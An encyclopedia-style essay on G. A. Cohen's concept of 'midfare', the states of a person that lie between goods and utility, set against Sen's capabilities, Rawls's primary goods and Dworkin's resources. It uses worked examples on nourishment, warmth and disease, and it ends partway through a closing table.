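# Cohen's midfare: the states that lie between goods and utility

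## The debate over what should be made equal

In political philosophy, midfare is what goods do to a person, apart from how the person feels about it. For example, food nourishes, a coat warms, and a drug clears malaria from the blood. G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), a Canadian-born philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford, coined the term for a dispute among egalitarians, who agree that justice requires some kind of equality but disagree about which kind. The dispute took its present form from a lecture that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave at Stanford University on 22 May 1979.

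Sen (1979) began *Equality of What?* by observing that moral philosophers had already offered many answers to the question in its title. The question matters because equality in one respect usually brings inequality in another. If two people have the same income but one must buy insulin, that person has less left for everything else. For both to have the same standard of health, their incomes would probably have to differ.

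Cohen borrowed Sen's title, *Equality of What?*, and made the question more exact. He wanted to know which aspect of a person's condition matters to egalitarians in itself, rather than as a cause, sign or proxy of something else that matters. Income might matter only because it buys health, a child's low weight only as evidence of hunger, and a poor address only as a rough proxy for poverty. In his 1985 lectures, *The Standard of Living*, Sen had drawn a similar line between things directly relevant to how well a person lives and things relevant only because of something else. Nobody in the debate supposed that equality must always override other values. Cohen (1990) asked in what respect people should become more equal when the loss in other values "is not intolerable".

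### Utility and goods

When Sen spoke, the two main candidates were utility and goods. Cohen uses "utility" and "welfare" interchangeably and distinguishes two senses. In the hedonic sense, utility is an agreeable state of consciousness, such as pleasure or contentment. In the preference sense, it is the satisfaction of what a person wants, which may bring no pleasure. If a woman wants the orchard she planted to outlive her, and it does, her preference is satisfied although she is not alive to enjoy it.

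Welfarism is Sen's name for the view that only utilities count in judging a state of affairs. Utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of utility, are welfarists. So are people who want everyone's utility to be equal.

John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set the terms for most of this debate, rejected welfarism. One of his reasons was that a welfarist must give full weight to the pleasure a bigot takes in other people's lack of liberty. Another was that equalising utility requires supplying champagne and caviar to a person whose expensive tastes nothing cheaper will satisfy, while others reach the same level of utility on what Sen calls "a sandwich and beer". Rawls thought that people should take responsibility for their own ends.

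Rawls proposed to compare people by their shares of primary goods, "things that every rational man is presumed to want". These include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Bernard Williams, in the London Review of Books, described them as multi-purpose goods that people would want in most social circumstances. Under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities in these goods are acceptable only if they work to the advantage of those who have least. Some primary goods cannot be bought. Cohen sets these aside and discusses the goods a person owns or could buy, against which Sen's objection has most force.

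### The man who cannot walk

Sen tested the candidates on one case, a disabled man whom he calls, in the vocabulary of the time, a "cripple" (Cohen's version has a paraplegic). Sen supposes that this man, A, gets half as much utility from any given income as B, whom he calls a "pleasure-wizard". In an illustration with numbers that are not Sen's, A and B share an income of 100. B gets √x units of utility from an income of x, and A gets ½√x.

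| What the distributor aims at | Income of A | Income of B | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utility | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Equal goods | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian moves money from A to B as long as the next unit adds more to B's utility than it takes from A's, which with these figures means until B has four times A's income. A is then worse off both because he gets less out of money and because he has less of it. Sen accepts that a disabled person might gain more than others from an extra pound, in which case a utilitarian would favour him, but points out that nothing guarantees this.

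A follower of Rawls leaves the division at 50 each, because a disability is not a shortage of primary goods and so is no reason to give A more. Equal shares leave A less able to get about than B, and Sen thinks this is too harsh a verdict. Rawls had defended his silence about such people on the grounds that hard cases can distract our moral perception by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answers that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake.

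Sen adds that the problem extends beyond hard cases. People's needs vary with health, climate, place, working conditions, temperament and even body size, which affects how much food and cloth a person requires. An index of goods might be a fair guide to who is better off if people were much alike, but the same bundle of goods does different things for different people. Sen finds an element of "fetishism" in treating the goods themselves as advantage, which he thinks lies in a relation between persons and goods.

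What goods do for people also depends on the society they live in. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) borrows an example from Adam Smith, who reported that in the England of his day a respectable labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. In a country without that custom, the same labourer could go out barefoot without shame.

A defender of goods can answer the charge of fetishism by counting people's bodily powers among their resources. A then starts with fewer resources than B and has a claim to have the difference made up. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, gave roughly this answer in 1981. The charge therefore applies more to goods in the narrow sense, and to Rawls's index as it stood, than to resources in a broader sense.

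So far the case seems to favour equal utility, the only aim in the table under which A gets more than half. Sen then supposes that A is cheerful, perhaps because he was born with a jolly disposition, expects little of life, or trusts in a reward after death. In the illustration, his cheerfulness adds 3.5 units to his utility at every level of income. With 50 each, A and B now each have a utility of 7.1, so a person who wants to equalise utility has no reason to give A anything extra. But A still cannot walk. If we think he has a claim to a wheelchair, that claim cannot rest on low utility, because his is not low, or on a shortage of goods, because he has what others have. Nor can it rest on his being an efficient producer of utility, because he is still a poor one.

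Sen's example counts against both the hedonic and the preference readings of utility, because A has a sunny temperament, which raises the pleasure in a person's life, and modest ambitions, which are easy to satisfy. In the 1985 lectures Sen turned to a more troubling case, deprived people whom social conditioning has taught to be satisfied with their lot. Their hardship, or the social order that imposes it, helps to produce their contentment, so an observer who relied on cheerful reports would find the least to correct among the people who were most resigned to their hardship.

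Sen calls his method a case-implication critique, in which he works out what a principle implies in a particular case and compares the result with our intuitions. It can persuade only people who share those intuitions, and a welfarist can reply that a man who is content has no claim to help. Most people will find that reply hard to accept in the wheelchair case, and harder still for poor people who have resigned themselves to their condition. Sen still gives utility some weight. He criticises Rawls for giving happiness no direct role, and says that a person's pleasures can count alongside objective facts such as whether he is hungry, cold or oppressed.

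### Functioning and capability

In a 1979 lecture, Sen proposed that neither candidate captures "basic capabilities", by which he meant a person's ability to do certain basic things. His examples were moving about, meeting one's nutritional requirements, having the means to be clothed and sheltered, and taking part in the life of the community. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* dates his use of the concept from this lecture and says he developed it through the 1980s and 1990s.

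In that later work he added a second term, "functioning", and often explained it with a bicycle. *Functioning and Capability* (Crocker 1995) distinguishes the bicycle, which is a good, from riding it, which is something a person does with the good, and from the mental state that goes with the ride, such as joy, boredom or fear. One can own a bicycle and even sit on it while it moves without riding it, as a child does when a parent pushes. One can also ride without enjoying it. The riding is the functioning, and a person who looks only at goods (the bicycle) or only at utility (any pleasure in the ride) will miss it.

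Crocker warns that the example could wrongly suggest that every functioning is a deliberate activity. Sen's definition includes any state of a person's existence. With food, it includes choosing to eat and eating, but also digesting the meal and being nourished by it, which are not deliberate. It also includes enjoying the meal, so a pleasure can be a functioning, and the example's separation of object, riding and pleasure is more a teaching device than a classification.

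Capability concerns what is open to a person. Sen represents the life someone actually leads as a list of how far they achieve each kind of functioning, such as being well nourished, mobile or well read. Their capability set contains every such list within their reach, of which they live out exactly one. If two neighbours both walk to work every day, but one has a bicycle and can ride it while the other has no alternative to walking, their functionings in this respect are the same but their capability sets differ. Two people with identical options may also choose quite different lives.

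### Two changes at once

Sen's proposal shifted egalitarians' attention from goods and utility to the condition of the person, which lies between them. It also shifted their attention from what a person has to what he or she could have. Either shift is possible without the other, as the bicycle example shows.

| | What she has | What she could have |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | She owns a bicycle | She could buy a bicycle |
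| Condition | She gets about by bicycle | She is able to get about by bicycle |
| Utility | She enjoys the ride | She could enjoy a ride if she took one |

In 1989 the American philosopher Richard Arneson argued for equal opportunity for welfare. His proposal is in the table's bottom row (welfare), but in the column for opportunities instead of outcomes. A government that tried to ensure every child was properly fed, and checked the children's growth instead of their parents' food budget, would move from the top row (goods) to the middle row (midfare) and stay in the left-hand column (outcomes).

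Sen's 1979 lecture uses "capability" for both changes. Sen complains that Rawls is concerned with good things "rather than with what these good things do to human ...", which shifts attention from goods to their effects on people. A few lines earlier, he says that Rawls's view lacks some notion of a person's being able to do things, which also shifts attention from the states people are in to the states they can achieve. The two changes differ because food can nourish someone who is unable to feed himself.

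Cohen's paper separates these changes. He agreed with Sen that neither goods alone nor utility alone is enough, and Sen had himself pointed out that this negative thesis does not depend on his constructive one. Cohen criticised the constructive thesis. He held that "capability" was the wrong word for the states between goods and utility, which he called "midfare", and argued that Sen's choice of word had led him to overrate activity and freedom in a person's well-being.

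He presented the paper in 1988 at a symposium of the World Institute for Development Economics Research (WIDER), a research centre of the United Nations University in Helsinki. *Recherches économiques de Louvain* published it in 1990 under the full title "Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities", and Cohen thanked Arneson and Sen, among others, for criticism of an earlier draft. In a companion article, "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice", published in *Ethics* in 1989, he set out more fully what he himself would equalise.

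Most later writers cite the 1993 version in *The Quality of Life*, the Oxford volume that grew out of the symposium. Sen edited the book with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. UNU-WIDER's contents list has Cohen's paper as the first chapter and Sen's "Capability and Well-Being", which contains his answer to Cohen, as the second. Princeton University Press reprinted *Equality of What?* in 2011, two years after Cohen's death, in a collection of his essays. A shorter piece on Sen's ideas of capability, freedom and control follows it.

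## What midfare is

Cohen defines midfare as the states that goods produce in a person and that determine the person's level of utility. He chose the name, modelled on "welfare", because these states lie midway between goods and utility. If a man puts on a coat and stops shivering, the coat is a good, his warmth is midfare, and his comfort is utility.

When a coat keeps a man warm in January, his warmth is midfare, but the coat and his ownership of it are not, because midfare is a state of a person. His warmth on a hot day in July is not midfare either, because goods must produce the state, although his body may be in the same condition as it was in January. Goods hardly ever produce such states on their own, however. A coat only slows the loss of the heat that the man's body makes, so "produce" has to mean something like "contribute to".

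The remaining part, that utility takes the value it does "in virtue of" midfare, has to apply to both senses of utility. In the hedonic sense, midfare causes utility, as when being warm makes the man comfortable. In the preference sense, the connection is closer. If he wanted to be warm, his being warm itself satisfies the preference, and nothing further has to happen in his mind. In both senses, his utility also depends on his temperament and expectations.

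Cohen also describes midfare as "posterior" to having goods and "prior" to having utility. These words describe an order of explanation. A man is warm partly because he has a coat, and comfortable partly because he is warm, but neither explanation works in reverse. In Sen's bicycle example, as Crocker sets it out, the bicycle likewise comes first, then the riding, then the rider's joy or boredom.

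Goods, midfare and utility usually come in that order in time, but they need not. A meal gives most of its pleasure at the table, hours before the body has finished absorbing it. That pleasure depends on eating, which is a different midfare state from nourishment. One good can therefore produce several midfare states at different times, each of which may or may not bring utility.

"Having" goods also has to be understood loosely. If a health ministry sprays the ponds around a village, the villagers benefit from an insecticide they never owned and may never have heard of.

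Cohen suggests that people ask about midfare when they say "How are you doing?", provided they don't mean "How are you feeling?" Someone might answer that she is over her pneumonia, has moved out of the damp flat and can get about on crutches. Her friend now knows a good deal about how her life is going, though she has said nothing about her mood and little about her possessions.

### Capabilities, their use, and what goods do unaided

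Her answer mixes different kinds of things, and Cohen distinguishes three. Goods give people capabilities, which they may or may not use. When people use these capabilities, goods help them carry out valuable activities and reach desirable states. Goods also cause some desirable states directly, without the person who benefits exercising any capability. Cohen's example is insecticide that kills malaria-carrying insects. The table applies his division to one woman in two respects.

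| What goods provide | Warmth | Protection from malaria |
|---|---|---|
| A capability | A stove and fuel make her able to heat her room | A bed net makes her able to sleep out of reach of mosquitoes |
| An activity or state reached by using the capability | She lights the stove and is warm | She hangs the net, sleeps under it and escapes infection |
| A state caused directly | The landlord's boiler keeps her room warm | Spraying kills the mosquitoes and she escapes infection |

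In each column, the last two rows end in the same state. Her blood is equally free of the parasite whether she hung a net every night or the ministry sprayed the ponds, so these two kinds differ in how she came to be in that state. An egalitarian who thinks it important that she not have malaria would need a special reason to count the benefit when she had worked for it and ignore it when she had not.

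Even if the net stays in a drawer, it has given her the ability to protect herself. Cohen therefore counts capability as part of midfare. His only objection to Sen's terminology is that capability is not all of midfare. He uses "capability" in its ordinary sense, for something a person can do if she chooses. Being warm or uninfected is a condition she is in, not something she can do in that sense.

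Cohen distinguishes what a person does with a good from what it does for her, though he grants that she usually has to do something with it, such as put on a coat or swallow a pill, before it benefits her. If she swallows a pill and it kills her parasites, a list of everything she can do and does with her goods would include swallowing the pill but not the death of the parasites. The difference is clearest when the person does nothing at all, as with babies or a patient on a hospital drip.

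Freedom from malaria is valuable partly because it lets people work, study and walk to market. But it also benefits a bedridden old man who would never have walked to market, because malaria destroys red blood cells and can damage the brain and kidneys. The harm it does him is more than the loss of abilities.

Sen's later word "functioning" comes closer to midfare, since it includes passive conditions such as being well nourished, but the two still differ. A pleasure can be a functioning, whereas Cohen's definition counts pleasure as utility. Midfare is produced by goods, but a functioning need not be, as when someone with good eyes sees a hill. An ability that a person never uses is part of her midfare, while Sen would place it in her capability set and not among her functionings.

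### An example with food

Cohen uses food to illustrate the difference between the three measures. A follower of Rawls looks at how much food a person has, a welfarist at the utility he gets from eating it, and Sen at how well nourished he is. The three can differ widely for the same person.

Ana and Ben each get 2,200 kilocalories (kcal) of food a day. Ana is small and works at a desk, so she needs 2,000. Ben is tall and carries bricks, so he needs 2,800. Ana rates her satisfaction with her food at 5 out of 10, and Ben rates his at 8. Ben grew up with less and is pleased to have regular meals, while Ana finds the food dull.

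| | Ana | Ben | Who is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods: food received | 2,200 kcal | 2,200 kcal | Neither |
| Midfare: share of energy need met | 110% | 79% | Ana |
| Utility: satisfaction | 5 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 | Ben |

Suppose another 600 kcal a day becomes available. An egalitarian who looks at goods gives Ana and Ben 300 each, which leaves Ben 300 short of what he needs. One who looks at nourishment gives all of it to Ben, who needs exactly that much more. One who looks at utility gives it to Ana, as long as more food would please her, although she already has more than her body uses. The choice of measure affects who should get the food as well as who counts as better off.

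Several facts about a person's body determine how much nourishment they get from a given amount of food. A large or muscular body uses more energy, even at rest. Hard physical work, growth, pregnancy, breastfeeding and fever also raise the amount of food a person needs, while old age usually lowers it. Intestinal worms and chronic diarrhoea reduce what the body keeps of the food, so a person can eat a full ration and remain undernourished. Writers on capability call these facts conversion factors, because they determine how far a good turns into a condition of the person. A second conversion, from Ben's condition to his satisfaction of 8, depends on his upbringing, expectations and temperament. A measure of goods reflects neither conversion, a measure of utility reflects both, and a measure of midfare reflects only the first.

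The percentages in the table, like any ratio of food to need, are only a convenient indication of Ben's midfare, which is the state of his body, including its reserves, strength and resistance to infection. A daily shortfall of 600 kcal comes to 4,200 a week, and a kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700, so Ben will at first lose roughly half a kilogram a week. As he gets lighter his body needs less, and he may also start to move less. Eventually his requirement could fall to 2,200 kcal, and then the table would show him meeting 100 per cent of his need even though he was thin and weak.

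Ana is also not 10 per cent better nourished than someone who gets exactly the food they need. Beyond a certain point, extra food does her no good, and over a long period it harms her. She is better nourished than Ben only because he gets too little.

### Each side's second choice

Cohen uses the sequence of goods, midfare and utility to address both Rawlsians, who judge a person's situation by goods, and welfarists, who judge it by utility. Welfarists complain that goods are too objective a measure because it neglects facts that distinguish one person from another. Rawlsians complain that utility is too subjective a measure because it gives such facts too much weight. Cohen argues that each side's complaint gives it a reason to prefer midfare to the other side's measure.

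The welfarist's reason for ranking utility above goods is also a reason for ranking midfare above goods. Welfarists say that people do not care about goods as such, only about the utility that goods bring. But people also care more about what goods do for them than about the goods themselves. Ben wants to be fed, and owning food he could not digest would not give him that. Some people do care about goods as such, like a miser who loves his coins, but they are exceptions to the welfarist's argument too.

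On the other side, Cohen finds three grounds for thinking utility too subjective. Rawls objects that it depends on volition, since people can form and revise their ends. Dworkin appeals to identification. A person who endorses an ambition as his own cannot also treat it as a handicap that others must make up for, as he might treat a craving he wishes he did not have. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon appeals to idiosyncrasy. A man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that does not make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help with getting enough to eat.

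Midfare arguably depends less than utility does on a person's attitudes and tastes. Ben gets 600 kcal a day less than his body needs whether or not he has decided to be content with less, whatever ambitions he identifies with, and however strange his tastes are. Rawlsians therefore have reason to rank midfare above utility.

The word "arguably" is needed. If Ben required 2,800 kcal because he had taken up marathon running, his shortfall would depend on his will, and he would presumably identify with the project that caused it. Other midfare states have even less to do with bodily needs. A cello and lessons may make a woman able to play the Bach suites, but only if she wants to enough to practise for years, and few people do. Her playing depends on volition, identification and idiosyncrasy almost as much as her pleasure in it does. So the comparison favours midfare most clearly for things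 like nourishment, warmth and health.

A welfarist might also object that Cohen's argument ranks goods too low. The man with the monument will satisfy more of his preferences with cash than with an adequate diet chosen for him, so a welfarist who could not observe utility might well prefer equal incomes to equal nourishment. Money may therefore be a useful proxy for utility, but Cohen asked what matters in itself, and a welfarist can use the proxy without believing that money matters more than what it does for people.

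The difficulty goes deeper on the Rawlsian side, because defenders of resources object to more than subjectivity. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge describes resourcists as denying that a public criterion of justice should take account of the different rates at which individuals convert resources into functionings. Such a resourcist would want Ana and Ben to have fair shares of income, without adjusting the shares for their metabolisms. They may still think midfare less bad than utility, since midfare involves one conversion and utility involves two. But someone worried mainly about intrusion might rank midfare last, because a state can ask about satisfaction with a questionnaire, while it may have to examine its citizens to find out how well nourished they are.

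Even if Cohen is right about the rankings, he has not yet given welfarists or Rawlsians a reason to give up their first choice. On his account, welfarists rank utility first, midfare second and goods third, while Rawlsians rank goods first, midfare second and utility third.

The arguments for moving from goods or utility to midfare also seem to support moving past it. The argument against goods is that they matter less than what they do for us, because we care about the effects. A welfarist will add that we care about an effect such as being warm because we enjoy it or want it. The argument against utility is that it is a subjective measure, and a Rawlsian will say that a person's stock of goods is a less subjective measure than the state of his body.

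To stop at midfare, one has to accept both the complaint against goods, that they are only a means to something in people's lives, and the complaint against utility, that contentment depends too much on temperament and will. Sen's example of a cheerful man who cannot walk supports both complaints, if we share the intuition that he should have a wheelchair. A welfarist who does not share it will accept only the complaint against goods. If she understands utility as the satisfaction of preferences, she can even agree that people care about walking for its own sake, because she will count that as another preference to satisfy.

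A second choice that both sides share can still be useful in practice. Suppose that a committee of a hundred has 45 Rawlsians, 45 welfarists and 10 members who put midfare first. Midfare beats goods by 55 to 45 with the welfarists' support, and it beats utility by the same margin with the Rawlsians' support. Development agencies that have to agree on something could reasonably welcome this result.

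The fact that two parties could settle on midfare is poor evidence that, as a matter of justice, midfare is what egalitarians should care about, and Cohen would have agreed. Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, recalls Cohen's view that it is a methodological mistake to build practical demands into a fundamental theory of justice. If an argument led into difficult territory, he thought, that was "just tough luck" and no reason to stop following it.

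One of Cohen's own cases suggests that egalitarians should not care only about midfare. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen 1989) considers a person who can move, but only with severe pain, and who needs a very expensive painkiller. Robeyns explains that Cohen used the case against Dworkin's equality of resources, which excludes welfare and so cannot support this person's claim to the drug. The case is also a problem for equalising midfare alone, because the person can already move and the drug would relieve a disagreeable state of consciousness, which on the hedonic reading is low utility. One could answer that moving without pain is itself a midfare state that the drug would produce, but that description of midfare already includes some utility.

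## Where midfare ends and goods or utility begin

If moving without pain counts as midfare, then midfare includes part of utility. It can also overlap with goods, because the ability to move may already count among a person's resources. Whether midfare is a distinct third category depends on how broadly one defines goods and utility.

### Bodily powers as resources

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man deciding how to leave his money to his children, who include a blind child, a playboy with expensive tastes, and a poet with humble needs. If the father wants them all to have equal welfare, the blind child and the playboy both have a claim to more than the poet, because both need more money to reach the same level. Dworkin thinks most people would accept the blind child's claim and refuse the playboy's.

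Dworkin counts physical and mental powers, but not tastes, among a person's resources, so the blind child, unlike the playboy, starts with less than the others.

Powers are hard to distribute. Under Dworkin's envy test, a division of resources is equal only if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle. People can often remove envy by trading, but they cannot trade physical and mental abilities, according to Pomona College's course notes on Dworkin. Dworkin therefore turns to insurance. Sighted people could buy cover against going blind, but no company would sell it to a person born blind, because there is no risk left to insure. For such cases, according to the Pomona College notes, Dworkin uses hypothetical insurance. He asks what cover people would have bought if they had all faced the risk, and compensates the blind person accordingly.

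If resources include a person's powers, then mobility is a resource, and we seem not to need midfare to explain why a man who cannot walk should get a wheelchair. Cohen saw this problem and noted in a footnote that Dworkin's resources do include powers. He called it a "worthwhile" and "difficult" exercise to distinguish such resources from capability and midfare, but he did not attempt it there.

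Midfare is easy to separate from goods if "goods" means things a person can own or buy. A wheelchair is a good, and the mobility it gives its user is midfare. The separation becomes difficult if bodily powers also count as resources, because the same state can then be both a resource and midfare. A bricklayer's strength, for example, is midfare because it comes partly from the food he has eaten, and a resource because he uses it to earn money for more food.

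The two measures can still give different results for how well off he is, because they value his strength differently. In *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne describes resourcists as valuing resources by their competitive value, which depends on supply and demand. Suppose the bricklayer's firm and others buy hoists. Builders now need less strength from their workers, so his strength is worth less as a resource, although he can lift as much as before. His midfare falls only if lower wages make him eat worse.

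People who receive equal compensation can also differ in midfare, for example in how mobile they are. Suppose two men cannot walk, and Dworkin's scheme pays each of them £15,000 a year. One lives in a flat town with ramps, buys a powered wheelchair and goes where he likes. The other lives at the top of a long flight of steps and cannot move house because his wife is too ill. He spends the money on books and music, and stays indoors. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* raises a related worry, that a person might receive a generous payment and still envy people without the handicap. Some handicaps may be so severe that no transfer of resources could remove the envy.

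Some midfare, such as the bedridden man's freedom from malaria, is also hard to describe as a power. Dworkin's scheme could still cover him, since people would presumably insure against malaria even if it would never keep them from work. But the size of the payment would depend on how much people in general want to avoid malaria, whereas measuring his midfare would mean testing whether he has the disease.

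Bodily powers overlap with the part of midfare that consists of abilities. But midfare also includes conditions that are not abilities, and we can assess it without asking what a person's condition would fetch or what others would pay to insure it. In many practical cases the difference is small. Vallentyne notes that people who measure justice by resources can count abilities among them, and can agree that a person with worse abilities should get more money or equipment.

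### Happiness, warmth and pain

Sen and Cohen draw the line between midfare and utility in different places. Sen counted being happy as a functioning, which Cohen found curious. In 1979 Sen had complained that a utility measure is based on a person's "mental reaction" to goods, and happiness seems to be such a reaction.

Sen had a reason to count happiness as a functioning, since being happy is one of the things a person can be, and nothing in his theory requires functionings to lie between goods and utility. He needs only to deny that happiness is the only functioning that matters. Cohen, however, must exclude happiness from midfare, because he defines midfare partly by contrast with utility, and a category that included happiness would no longer be an alternative to utility.

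The line between midfare and utility can be fine in the case of warmth. Dworkin observes that people can enjoy physical stimulation, such as food, sun or cold, without first having a preference for it. Someone lying in the sun is warm and enjoys it, and it would be odd to ask which came first. But being warm and feeling warm can differ. A glass of whisky widens the blood vessels in the skin, so the drinker feels warmer while his body loses heat faster. A woman whose fever is rising may shiver and ask for blankets even though her temperature is 39°C.

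Feeling warm also differs from enjoying the warmth. Two people in a sauna may both feel very hot, but one may love it while the other wants to leave. We can therefore count body temperature and the sensation of heat as midfare, and only the enjoyment as hedonic welfare.

Pain is more difficult, because being disagreeable is almost part of what pain is. Some patients who take morphine report that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, so the sensation and the distress can separate, though they usually don't. When a tablet stops a headache, the main benefit is that an unpleasant feeling has gone.

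The tablet's effect on the nervous system is not enough to count as midfare, because every pleasure involves some activity in the nervous system. If that were enough, every pleasure would come with its own midfare, and measuring midfare would amount to measuring pleasure.

It is better to treat pain relief as utility and its further effects as midfare. If a painkiller lets a woman sleep through the night or bend her knee, her sleep and the movement of her knee are midfare. Cohen's patient who needs the expensive painkiller mainly gains utility from it. He may have a strong claim to it, but that claim does not rest on midfare.

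The preference sense of utility raises a different problem. If a man wants to be well nourished, his nourishment satisfies that preference, so one might conclude that his nourishment is his welfare. The philosopher Joseph Van Weelden's *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* examines the version of the desire-satisfaction theory in which the desired state of affairs is itself what is good for a person. On that version, the conclusion seems right. On the other common version, the good thing is the combination of wanting something and getting it, so nourishment is only one part of what is good for him.

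On both versions, we can still tell midfare from preference welfare by changing the man's preference and leaving his body alone. Suppose he joins a sect and comes to believe that he ought to be thin and weak. He is as well nourished as before, so his midfare is the same, but his preference welfare has changed because he no longer wants to be in that condition.

### If welfare is a list that includes health

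Many philosophers hold that welfare is neither pleasure nor the satisfaction of preferences. On an objective theory, certain things, usually including health, knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not he enjoys or wants them. Dworkin treats objective theories as a separate class of theories of welfare and says he will consider them only briefly. Cohen sets them aside in a footnote because, he says, most philosophers would regard them as alternatives to any welfare theory. As evidence he cites Scanlon, who would describe his own theory as opposed to welfarism, although it is an objective theory of welfare in Dworkin's sense.

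This is a reasonable choice of words, but it means that midfare lies between goods and welfare only if welfare is subjective. On an objective theory, when food makes Ben healthier, his better health is already part of his welfare, rather than something that leads to it as a warm coat leads to comfort.

This also affects the claim that welfarists should rank midfare second, because a welfarist who counts health as part of welfare already ranks it first. She does not need midfare to explain why a cheerful man who cannot walk should have a wheelchair, since being able to get about is, on her view, either part of welfare or necessary for something that is.

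Midfare would still differ from objective welfare. Friendship may be part of a good life, but goods do not produce it, except in the sense that a telephone or a train fare helps friends keep in touch. Midfare also includes abilities that a person never uses, and few lists of objective goods would count the protection available from an unused bed net as good for its owner in itself. The two overlap mainly where goods produce states that are good for a person regardless of attitude, such as health and mobility. These are also the midfare states that egalitarians discuss most.

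### Vallentyne's argument

Vallentyne compares Sen's view that justice concerns capabilities, understood as opportunities to function, with the view that it concerns opportunities for well-being, which he attributes to Arneson, the economist John Roemer and, loosely, Cohen. He argues that the most plausible form of the capability view is the same as a slightly broadened form of the well-being view.

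He begins by arguing that all functionings count. They include mental states, activities and conditions of the body, and bad ones, such as pain, as well as good ones. A theory limited to desirable functionings would miss much of what makes some lives worse than others. Functionings that are not basic also count. Singing beautifully is not necessary for a good human life, but it can greatly improve one, and any functioning might affect the quality of somebody's life in some circumstances.

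Vallentyne argues that even a theory of justice that aims only to bring everyone up to a minimum should first count everything that adds to the value of a person's opportunities, including singing, and then ignore improvements above the minimum. He accepts that governments will have to select the functionings that are most important and easiest to assess, but his claim is about basic principles.

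He then asks which opportunities count. A woman in a temporary coma cannot get herself fed, but if the people around her would feed her through a drip, she has what Vallentyne calls effective freedom to be nourished. The difference between her and a patient whom nobody will feed should matter to justice, so the relevant opportunities cannot be limited to those a person controls.

Vallentyne also limits which capabilities matter to justice. He imagines Diligent and Indolent, who start adult life with the same capabilities. Diligent works hard to develop hers while Indolent prefers short-term pleasures, so years later Diligent has far better capabilities. Vallentyne thinks Indolent has no claim to compensation, because justice is concerned only with capabilities that people have through brute luck, meaning luck they could not reasonably have influenced. He admits that this step is controversial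 and harder to defend than the others, because it excludes something instead of including it.

At this point the capability view and the view that justice concerns opportunities for a good life are both about all the ways of living that luck has made available to a person. These could be valued by the person's experiences, by an objective standard of a good life, or by everything the person has reason to value, which could include the health of the environment as well as her own life. Vallentyne leaves the choice open because a supporter of either view could adopt any of these standards. The opportunity view needs adjusting only to allow for goals beyond a person's own well-being and for the possibility that having options is valuable in itself.

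Vallentyne argues that the opportunity view, like the capability view, does not assume that enough of one thing can always make up for the lack of another. In his example, one of two people has multiple sclerosis. If no sum of money makes up for the disease, equality of opportunity for well-being requires curing it if possible, and otherwise giving all the money to the person who has it, who would still be worse off than the healthy person. A capability theorist would reach the same judgement.

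If Vallentyne is right, two people can accept the same capability view and still disagree about Sen's cheerful man. They agree on which ways of living are open to him, but one values these by how happy they would make him and concludes that he lacks nothing, while the other uses an objective standard that includes getting about and concludes that he needs a wheelchair. Vallentyne concludes that the main task is to find the right theory of value for functionings and for the opportunities to achieve them.

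This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hoped that a word for people's states would settle what egalitarians should care about. A category that includes every state of a person includes happiness, so someone who cares only about happiness can adopt it without changing his mind. Midfare avoids this problem because Cohen excludes utility from it. But Vallentyne would then ask why justice should ignore a person's pleasure or pain, which affects the quality of his life. This is an objection to equalising only midfare, which Cohen did not propose. Midfare can still be a useful name for one part of a person's condition, if we can specify which part.

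### Cases that fit only part of the definition

Under Cohen's definition of midfare, goods must produce the state and utility must depend on it. Both conditions hold in ordinary cases, such as wearing a coat in January, but in others only one does.

Cohen uses sunlight as an example, although it is not a good in the economist's sense, because it is not scarce and nobody has to pay for it. A child who plays outdoors makes vitamin D in her skin, while a nurse who works nights may take it as a tablet. If only things with a price could produce midfare, the nurse's vitamin D would be midfare and the child's would not, even though their blood might be identical. It seems better to count both goods and physical surroundings as sources of midfare. A man's warmth on a hot July day would then be midfare too, but Cohen's strict wording would exclude it.

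A deficiency can change a person's midfare before it changes how she feels. When a woman's diet contains too little iron, her body first draws on its stores, and she may feel well for months. During that time the falling stores do not affect her hedonic welfare. On the preference reading they may, since if she wants to be healthy, the shortage may already frustrate that preference without her knowing. If she dies in an accident before she notices anything, the shortage never affects how she feels, but it was still a fact about what her food was doing for her.

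Preferences about distant things show the opposite, because utility can change while the person's state does not. Dworkin's example is people who care about conserving kinds of beauty they will never see. Suppose a man gives money to protect a remote forest, the forest survives, and nobody tells him. His preference is satisfied, but nothing in his body, mind or abilities has changed. Utility in the preference sense therefore depends only partly on midfare. If he later reads that the forest is safe, he gains a belief and perhaps some pleasure, but his preference was already satisfied.

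Goods can also harm people. Cigarettes damage the lungs, and lead paint can damage a child's brain. Goods produce these states, which often lower utility, so the states fit the definition of midfare as well as nourishment does. "Midfare" must therefore be a neutral word, like "temperature", that covers bad states as well as good ones, as Vallentyne says functionings must.

Finally, utility can affect midfare. A widower's weight is low in April partly because he was too miserable to cook in March. His low weight and weakness may then worsen his mood in May. His thinness is still midfare, because it results from how little he eats, but midfare comes before utility only within a particular period. His weight is also evidence of his mood, so a measure of midfare is not wholly independent of how people feel.

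A definition that fits these cases is narrower than Cohen's on the side of utility and slightly wider on the side of goods. Midfare is any state of a person, good or bad, that goods or physical surroundings help to produce and that we can describe without saying whether the person enjoys or wants it. This definition drops Cohen's requirement that utility depend on the state, although utility usually does.

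| Case | Do goods produce it? | Does utility depend on it? | Midfare on the narrower definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting about in a wheelchair | Yes | Usually | Yes, and also a resource if powers count as resources |
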